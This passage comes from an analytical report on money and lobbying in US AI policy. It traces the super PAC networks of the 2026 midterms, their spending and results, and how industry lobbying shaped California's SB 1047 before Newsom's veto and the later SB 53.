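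That is strong evidence of a common agency, but it doesn't identify the clients. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Several campaigns promoted Nvidia's interests, but Nvidia's supporters could have paid for those without involving the company. The most common themes were the administration's line on China and chips, and attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. Urban Legend seems to have had clients who disagreed, so its campaigns can't all be one sponsor's plan.

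### The Targeted Victory network

The same caution applies to the consultancy that connects much of the campaign against AI laws. Transformer, in *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, used company filings and job histories to trace people who had worked at Targeted Victory:

- Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm, runs Leading the Future with Vlasto.
- Nathan Leamer, a former vice president of the firm, is the executive director of Build American AI.
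- Jill Barclay, a former managing director, is Build American AI's legal president.
- Josh Arnold, a former executive, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 and is registered to lobby on AI.

Some of them had worked on the cryptocurrency industry's political campaigns, as had Vlasto, a spokesman for the industry's super PAC network, Fairshake. Meta is a former client of Targeted Victory. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired the firm to turn the public against TikTok.

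These connections explain how tactics could spread from one industry to another, and they make it easy for the people involved to consult each other. But as with shared lobbyists, two clients of one consultant may know nothing of each other's plans, and former employees don't take orders from their old firm. Shared direction is stronger evidence of coordination because somebody can decide for several organisations. If Moffatt and Vlasto changed their minds about a bill, Leading the Future's position would change. Nobody has shown that Targeted Victory could change Andreessen Horowitz's position by calling Arnold, or Meta's because Meta was once a client.

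There is good evidence of shared direction within Leading the Future's own network. Leamer told Transformer that Moffatt and Vlasto run the super PAC, which funds Build American AI. The super PAC's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said that those two alone make all decisions on candidates, policy and operations. Hunt said this to deny that OpenAI was in control, but it also supports the claim that the network has common leadership.

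It is harder to establish whether OpenAI contributed. On 3 May 2026, Leamer texted Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they deal with Moffatt and Vlasto. Hunt replied that neither Leading the Future nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor Greg Brockman nor his wife had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

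These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, so their money could have reached the nonprofit indirectly. Leamer may also have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman. Even so, his messages are evidence that a senior figure in the network thought of OpenAI as a funder and believed that funders had influence, though they don't show that OpenAI gave instructions.

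On 1 June, under pressure from its employees, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which acknowledged that AI companies should be clear about how they promote their policies. According to Transformer, the statement denied that OpenAI directs Leading the Future or can see into its operations, and criticised tactics such as astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. It did not mention the role of OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, in setting up the super PAC. OpenAI says he was consulted then and has no current involvement. People in AI policy circles also believe that Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead the super PAC. Neither organisation denied this when Transformer asked, though the lack of a denial does not confirm it.

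Congressional offices may not distinguish between OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that they routinely attribute the super PAC's wishes to OpenAI because OpenAI executives fund it. If he is right, OpenAI's president could influence legislators through the super PAC even if the company never gave it an order.

The network has also moved closer to OpenAI's positions. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after OpenAI did, though only once the bill had passed. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Bores. OpenAI's influence could explain these changes, but so could public hostility to the super PAC's earlier campaign. The endorsements are some evidence against the idea that Andreessen Horowitz controls the network, since the firm's American Innovators Network opposed both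 bills.

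## Following the election money

Super PACs are easier to trace than websites or influencers, because the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes their reports of what they raise and what they spend on each federal candidate. In the 2026 midterms, most of the money spent over AI policy passed through two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework in place of differing state laws, while Public First wants stricter safety rules and has fought attempts to override the states.

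### Two networks with one design

Each network has a main super PAC that collects money, an affiliate for each party, and an issue-advocacy nonprofit. In the table below, the figure for American Mission comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which adds up FEC filings as of 22 November. The other figures come from Transformer's *Think Big*, *Building the Future*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*, which use FEC filings up to early December.

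| Super PAC | Network | Role | Spent for or against federal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Leading the Future | Collects money and passes it on | None |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democratic races | $18.8 million |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Republican races | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | Candidates who favour data centres, from October 2026 | $2.5 million |
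| Public First | Public First | Collects money and passes it on | None |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | Helps Democrats | $18.5 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First | Republican races | $7.9 million |

The nonprofits are Build American AI, which paid influencers to warn about China, and Public First Action.

Most of Leading the Future's money came from a few large donors. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million in receipts for August to December 2025. About half came from A16Z Capital Management, an Andreessen Horowitz company, and the filing attributes $12.5 million each to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as partners. Some outlets credit this single payment to the firm and others to its founders, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity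 gave $100,000.

The Brockmans gave $25 million of their own money, not OpenAI's. Citation Needed also groups donations by related company, so it lists an AI company as having given $25 million, the same amount the Brockmans gave. A reader could easily mistake that for a corporate donation.

The network's announced total is not a reliable measure of the money it had. It said it raised $125 million in 2025, and by April it claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed found only $80.8 million in its super PACs' filings for the whole election cycle. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, whose income is not public, and some was probably never paid. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and the investor Ron Conway said in October that he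 would not donate again, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit.

It is also hard to see whom the committees pay. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed in February, shows $113,611 going to Lantern Production Consultants, a Nevada company, for digital advertising in the race against Alex Bores, but not who made the advertisements or where they ran. Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission route virtually all their payments through shell companies.

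### The crypto model, and advertisements that leave out AI

Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the crypto super PAC where Josh Vlasto also works. Andreessen and Horowitz fund both. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million to help unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, according to the Los Angeles Times. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency. Other industries noticed this sequence, but it doesn't prove that the election money produced the law.

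Fairshake and Leading the Future share donors and staff, but they haven't always supported the same candidates. In 2024 Fairshake spent $2.3 million supporting the opponent of Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, and in 2026 Leading the Future backed Buckhout.

Fairshake's advertisements talked about issues voters cared about and left out cryptocurrency. Leading the Future's advertisements likewise leave out AI. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, told the Los Angeles Times that the group was there to help the candidates, not to keep raising its own cause. This makes practical sense, because an advertisement praising a candidate for helping AI companies would probably lose votes. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, and most voters thought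 its risks outweighed its benefits.

Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, calls such advertisements "pretextual" and says any message from the group will almost certainly be dishonest. But both networks use them. The Los Angeles Times quoted one from Public First's network that used a line from President Trump to praise Representative Celeste Maloy, and one from Leading the Future's network that praised Representative Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), researchers had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups in federal and state races by August, and most did not discuss AI.

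A victory for either network's candidate is therefore very weak evidence of what voters think of AI law, although the candidate usually knows who paid.

### Meta, Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Meta spends its own money, mainly on state elections, where candidates' finances mostly appear in state records rather than the FEC's. It announced $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee. By June 2026 both were dormant, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, while smaller Meta committees in Texas and Illinois had spent $1.9 million. Adding the announced $65 million to other groups' actual spending would therefore inflate the total.

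Public First is harder to classify. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not be used to "influence federal elections", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. A spokesman told CNBC that the gift was for educating the public about AI policy (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Many accounts nonetheless describe Public First as Anthropic's super PAC. The condition probably matters less than it seems to, because a gift for education can free other donations for elections.

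Anthropic's employees have given separately. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million, and five colleagues gave about $2.2 million between them. These donations made up 64% of what the super PAC had raised by the end of September. Staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also gave to it.

Most of the network's election money came from elsewhere, though. Excluding transfers among themselves, the three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million by then, about $24.3 million (82%) of it from Public First Action. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, none of that came from Anthropic's gift, and the public doesn't know whose money it was. Carson says the donors include employees of several AI companies. The industry's super PACs are more open about their donors than the safety advocates' are, since the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz account for more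 than nine-tenths of the money in Leading the Future's filings.

Public First Action had raised over $80 million by 30 June, of which $20 million came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In September, Scripps News reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. A quarter is more likely, because half would mean that Anthropic had given another $20 million since June without the total rising.

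Democratic organisers launched the super PAC Guardrails Alliance in June 2026, with support from tech workers, to oppose groups like Leading the Future. It supports both AI safety rules and workers' rights. It had only about $400,000 at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but it later spent more than $1 million in each of two House races.

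### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target. CNBC attributes this largely to his push for a stricter version of the act than the one the governor signed. The group now supports the signed version.

Its advertisements attacked him from the left for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration agency ICE, and told Democratic voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said the claims were false and that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had donated to Leading the Future.

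Think Big, part of the industry's network, spent $8.16 million against Bores. That is about half of the $15.03 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the safety network, spent for him. Bloomberg's rounded figures, $8 million and $15 million, match these. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives a lower figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC's support of Bores, $13.2 million as of October. The primary was in June, so spending after October can't explain the gap, but the two trackers may treat amended filings differently. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers pro-safety super PACs in general. Citation Needed also recorded spending for Bores by Guardrails Alliance and by You Can Push Back, a committee of the Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen, which would explain part of the difference.

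Not all the outside money in the race was AI money. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, according to HR NEWS (2026). Together with Think Big's spending, that makes about $18 million on Lasher's side, roughly level with the $15–19 million on Bores's.

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. People close to the race explain the result in several ways:

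- **The attacks worked.** Bores lost by about four points, a margin small enough for $8 million of advertising to have made the difference. But his allies had far more money with which to answer it.
- **Lasher was the stronger candidate anyway.** He had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul, Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Rogelberg reports that he was the favourite.
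- **The attacks helped Bores.** Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores himself had called the group's openness about its motives "nothing but a benefit so far". However, $15 million of friendly advertising could also explain why he rose.

Polls from the campaign don't settle the matter. In March each network gave Transformer a poll, and only Public First's showed Bores in the lead (*Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*). Groups choose which polls to release, so neither is good evidence. The second explanation seems the most likely to be the main one, because Lasher would have had those advantages without any AI money. Nobody has shown whether Think Big's advertisements lost Bores votes or won him some.

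The result also did little to advance the industry's policy position. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending look contradictory, but most of them can be reconciled with the FEC filings.

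The lowest recent figure is $29 million, from a Newsweek count cited in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. It covers what pro-AI groups spent supporting candidates. Citation Needed puts the Leading the Future network's spending at $37.3 million, and the difference between the two figures is almost exactly the $8.2 million that the network spent against Bores.

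In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed FEC records for The Intercept and found that both networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries alone, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. Two other counts add up to about the same amount. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to TechCrunch figures in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Citation Needed reported $23.3 million for Public First's network as of October, before the network had spent much on the general election.

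UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's total of about $78.5 million. This total is higher because it includes other safety groups and general-election spending up to 20 October. Primaries account for 74% of it.

Bloomberg's post-election totals are the hardest to check. They are at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, while federal filings show about $37.6 million and $26.4 million spent on candidates. State races explain some of the gap for Leading the Future, which spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's election for governor. Public First's $63 million figure comes from the group itself. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047, and its nonprofit can pay for issue advertising, but more than $30 million of its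 total has no public breakdown.

Which network spent more depends on the figures used. The industry's network spent more than the safety network on federal candidates, according to FEC filings, but the safety network spent more overall, according to Bloomberg's figures.

### Reading the November results

Bloomberg counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, or 85%. Public First had 10 winners out of 17, or 59%. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, so its final win rate could reach 90%.

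Neither rate is a good measure of influence, because many of the candidates would have won anyway. Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, where one party nearly always wins. A group that backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with an even chance would expect 42 winners out of 48 without changing a single vote, one more than Leading the Future had. These odds are invented, but they show how easily a group with no effect could achieve such a record.

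A count of winners also gives large and small efforts the same weight. Public First's network spent $262,625 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won. Crypto groups spent about $14.1 million in the same race, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*, so Public First can claim little of the credit. More than half of the network's reported spending on candidates went to Bores, who lost.

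Close races are more informative, but there were few of them. Bot Mutiny reports Sledge's finding that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates in general elections. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

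| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: about $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Buckhout lost |
| Montana, 1st House district | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |
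| Florida, 25th House district | Leading the Future: about $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), both in the primaries | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th House district | Public First: about $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |

These losses don't prove the money was useless either. Democrats gained 29 House seats and seven Senate seats, by CryptoPotato's count, and all three losing candidates in the table whom Leading the Future supported were Republicans. Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Some of the spending may have backfired, because Democratic advertisers used her backing from the AI industry against her, telling voters that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign".

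Sherrod Brown lost his 2024 election in Ohio after the crypto industry spent $40 million to help his opponent. In 2026 the industry spent more than $64 million trying to stop him, and he won. The opponents and the national mood were different, and those differences evidently mattered more than the extra $24 million.

Money may have more effect in primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates and can't choose by party. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. In Illinois, Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won her primary, though crypto and pro-Israel groups supported her too. It spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. In early July CNBC found that 25 of the group's 28 candidates had won their primaries, but Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI groups usually back incumbents,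 who overwhelmingly win. A better test of the group's effect would compare the open-seat candidates it supported with similar candidates it didn't.

Even in a friendly district, a candidate who wins the primary can still lose the general election. After the first primaries in March, Axios wrote in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) that three wins in Republican seats were "all but guaranteeing three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers". One of the three winners, Buckhout in North Carolina, lost in November.

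Winners do not always support their backers' agenda. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat for whom the network spent $1.1 million, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat with almost $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to the group's view.

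### Is the aim to frighten legislators?

Critics say that Leading the Future never needed to win many races. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the group sought to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Kovacevich, who sees a similar purpose on both sides, told Rogelberg that such strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians": legislators who push for AI regulation without the industry will face attacks, and Public First will support them if they do. On this view, spending $8 million against one candidate in Manhattan could be worthwhile, because every legislator considering a similar bill would hear of it.

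Good evidence of deterrence would be a legislator who dropped or weakened a bill after a threat, with an email or an aide's account giving the threat as the reason. Sponsorship records could also help. If the threat works, sponsorship of AI safety bills should have fallen among legislators who face difficult primaries, relative to colleagues with secure seats, since the group launched in August 2025.

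The public evidence falls well short of that. In February, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, told the Los Angeles Times that "Democrats and Republicans are scared" of a repeat of Fairshake's success. He works with congressional offices and may well have heard this from members, but he is also an advocate describing other people's fears. Saurav Ghosh of Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working", but did not name a legislator who had changed position.

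Legislators who have spoken publicly mostly sound defiant. Doug Fiefia won election to the Utah Senate after criticising AI super PAC money, and says he will keep working on AI policy there. After the midterms, Representative Greg Casar of Texas called on the new House majority to protect people from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised subpoenas. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members will be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. In an NBC exit poll cited by Bloomberg, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

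These statements are a biased sample, because a legislator who decided not to sponsor a bill would have no reason to announce it. Still, the defiant candidates' victories should make future threats less frightening. Sherrod Brown's second Ohio campaign shows what partial deterrence might look like. He had been one of the crypto industry's main critics, but in 2026 he said crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", while promising to take on the "crypto/data center crowd". His earlier defeat may have made him more careful, or he may have changed his mind.

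Money can also deter without being spent. Leading the Future's network reported having $34 million in cash shortly before the election, and it plans to spend again in 2028.

Leading the Future describes its purpose differently. Its co-leader Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it supports candidates who understand the need for a national framework, and after Bores's defeat Vlasto said this framework should have "strong and smart guardrails". Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in response to the midterm results that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition. He is right about the votes, though this doesn't answer the charge of intimidation. Democrats will have at least 54 senators, so they may need as many as six Republicans to pass a federal safety law, while 41 senators can block one. In September the group announced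 $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in four states.

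## Tracing lobbying through the state safety bills

Election spending is only indirect evidence of how influence changes a law. The state safety bills allow a closer test, because researchers can put the dated drafts, letters and votes from California, New York and Illinois in chronological order.

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single decision. The researcher sets out the steps of the decision by date and asks, at each step, whether the proposed cause explains what happened better than the alternatives do. If a company asks legislators to delete a clause and the clause disappears a month later, the dates show only that the company could have been the cause. The causal claim is stronger if the request was specific, few others had made it, and the bill's sponsor says he acted on it, but weaker if the sponsor had his own reasons for the change. The researcher also examines refused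 requests, because looking only at successful ones would overestimate the company's power.

### SB 1047 and its opponents

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. It also covered some versions that another company had fine-tuned, or trained further. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a detailed safety and security protocol. The developer then had to test the model, and could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or $500 million in damage from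 a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

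Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made one of the most detailed public cases against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm argued that the bill would cover start-ups, expose their founders to criminal liability, favour closed models over open ones, and unlawfully burden trade between states. It also argued that federal law already punished the harms in question. Meta, Google, the start-up investor Y Combinator, and some academics and open-source developers also opposed the bill. Meta had another channel for its opposition in the AI Alliance, which lobbied against SB 1047, according to Field.

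OpenAI came out against the bill late. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve America's lead over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it if it reached him (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

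Members of Congress from Wiener's own party also objected, writing to Newsom on 15 August and to the speaker of the state Assembly four days later. In the second letter, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed that month's amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". An earlier letter to Wiener from Representative Zoe Lofgren, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cited news that Meta would withhold a model from Europe. Andreessen Horowitz had used the same example in a letter a few days before. This could be a shared talking point, but the news was only a few weeks old and most people working on AI policy would have seen it.

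The opponents had different interests. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, so it had no reason to share Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the bill favoured closed models. The letters are more consistent with a loose alliance than with coordinated messaging.

### Who got what in the August amendments

According to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), legislators amended SB 1047 five times in the Senate, between 20 March and 16 May, and five times in the Assembly, on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The package of amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August and the Assembly adopted on 19 August is the best documented.

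Three weeks before the announcement, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee a long list of changes. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them, and said it might or might not if they made only some. The final text partly matches the list.

| Anthropic's request of 23 July | Did the final text do it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Yes, though an existing agency took over its main powers and its oversight board grew from five members to nine |
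| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Yes |
| Make the quality of a developer's safety plan a factor in judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
| Set a cost threshold for fine-tuning, of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Mostly: the threshold was $10 million |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: most penalties on developers required harm or imminent risk, but yearly audits stayed |
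| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | No |
| Drop identity checks on buyers of large amounts of cloud computing | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

It is hard to say how much Anthropic influenced the changes it sought and got, because others wanted some of them too. Andreessen Horowitz had also criticized the perjury clause, the new division's wide discretion, and the lack of a cost threshold for fine-tuning. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, credited conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders". He wrote that the amendments dropped the pricing rule after feedback from start-ups and larger companies, and dropped the division after stakeholders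 complained of excessive overhead.

This is good evidence that lobbying changed the text. The requests were specific and came before the changes, the changes matched them closely, and a sponsor of the bill gave the requests as the reason. The evidence is much stronger that companies and their allies influenced the bill as a group than that any one of them did.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly. But the amendments also made parts of the bill stricter. The successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the start of yearly audits moved from 2028 to 2026, a change neither Anthropic nor Andreessen Horowitz had requested. Calvin adds that auditors would face binding rules instead of only guidance.

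The concessions won over only part of the industry. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks, though it still disliked the powers left to auditors and the state agency. OpenAI announced its opposition two days after the Assembly adopted the amendments. The bill then passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate by 29 to 9. The campaign against SB 1047 therefore failed to stop the bill in the legislature, although that was where the companies' requests had the most visible effect.

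### Could developers have gone to jail?

One of the angriest arguments over SB 1047 was about whether it could send startup founders to prison. Andreessen Horowitz said publicly that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on startups and their founders", and Wiener called this misleading.

Until 19 August the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The legislature acknowledged in its summary that this expanded the crime of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill created some criminal liability, because an executive who knowingly lied to the state in a certificate could have been prosecuted. But the bill did not make it a crime to build a dangerous model or to underestimate its risks in good faith.

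Andreessen Horowitz argued that honest executives would still be in danger, because they would have to certify uncertain things such as the magnitude of possible harms, and might face charges for leaving out a severe but unlikely outcome. But the firm also explained that perjury in California requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts in question, which weakens this argument because an honest mistake about a remote risk would involve neither. A better argument in the same letter was that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

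The August amendments replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance." Calvin wrote that they left the bill with no new criminal liability. After those amendments, the claim was false as well as misleading about the bill's purpose.

The claim that SB 1047 would burden start-ups was also partly true in July. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the threshold for fine-tuned models counted computing operations but had no minimum cost, so more models would exceed it as computing became cheaper. The August version addressed this by adding a $10 million minimum. The firm also wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that amount, but the bill counted only the computing used for one model. The firm also said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law,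 but the final text puts the main duties on whoever trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the thresholds.

Supporters stretched the facts too, although less dramatically:

- According to Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener had written that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. This was nearly right, but it left out fine-tuned models, which had no minimum cost at the time.
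- He had also denied that the bill created new liability for start-ups, by the firm's account. Few start-ups would have crossed the thresholds, but any that did would have faced penalties that existing law did not contain.
- Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* called SB 1047 "a light touch, commonsense measure". That is a matter of opinion, but a ban on risky releases, compulsory audits and penalties in the tens of millions are heavy by comparison with every state frontier law since.
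- Wiener said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". The arguments that Silicon Republic reported were indeed about innovation, talent and federal authority. A company can reasonably object to a state acting at all, though, without objecting to a particular clause.

### Two polls with opposite answers

Each side also produced polls. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 59% of Californians supported SB 1047 in July 2024 and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against.

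The wording can explain most of the difference. The institute told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions, and it mentioned no costs. The chamber told people that the bill would create a new state agency, could fine small start-ups potentially tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out the orders of state bureaucrats, and might lead companies to leave California and take jobs with them.

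The institute's description was closer to the bill, though one-sided. The chamber's figure for fines was about right for a company that trains a $100 million model, but such a company is hardly a small start-up. The August amendments also removed the proposed agency from the bill. Few voters would have known enough about SB 1047 to correct either description. The polls are therefore evidence that people like safety tests and dislike bureaucrats, but weak evidence about whether Newsom's veto went against public preference.

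### The veto

Newsom (2024) explained his veto on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

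The bill's text gives his first reason some support. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. Critics had made a similar argument during the debate, according to the Carnegie Endowment. His complaint that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system is less fair, because the duties concerned only critical harms, even though they applied to the whole model whatever people used it for.

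Lobbying could have persuaded him. Companies, investors and members of Congress had all asked him or the legislature to stop the bill, his message praised California's AI industry at length, and he shared the critics' worry about innovation. A year later he signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. So his objection to size-based thresholds probably wasn't decisive by itself. He may have minded the threshold less because SB 53 attached lighter duties to it.

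Other facts weaken the case that the companies' lobbying caused the veto. Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. By his count, California is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, so he had reason to worry about driving them away even if none of them lobbied him. Prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which gave him political cover that no company could have supplied.

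The evidence therefore shows that lobbying changed the text of SB 1047, but not that it caused the veto. A record of what companies told the governor's office in September 2024, or an aide's account of what changed the governor's mind, could settle whether lobbying caused the veto.

### SB 53: the second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Its contributors included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had supported it. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure, which Brookings describes as choosing transparency over controls or restrictions on what models can do.

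| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Before training | Safety protocol, security measures, full shutdown capability | No equivalent |
| Safety plan | Detailed contents set by law | Company publishes its own framework on catastrophic risk |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
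| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

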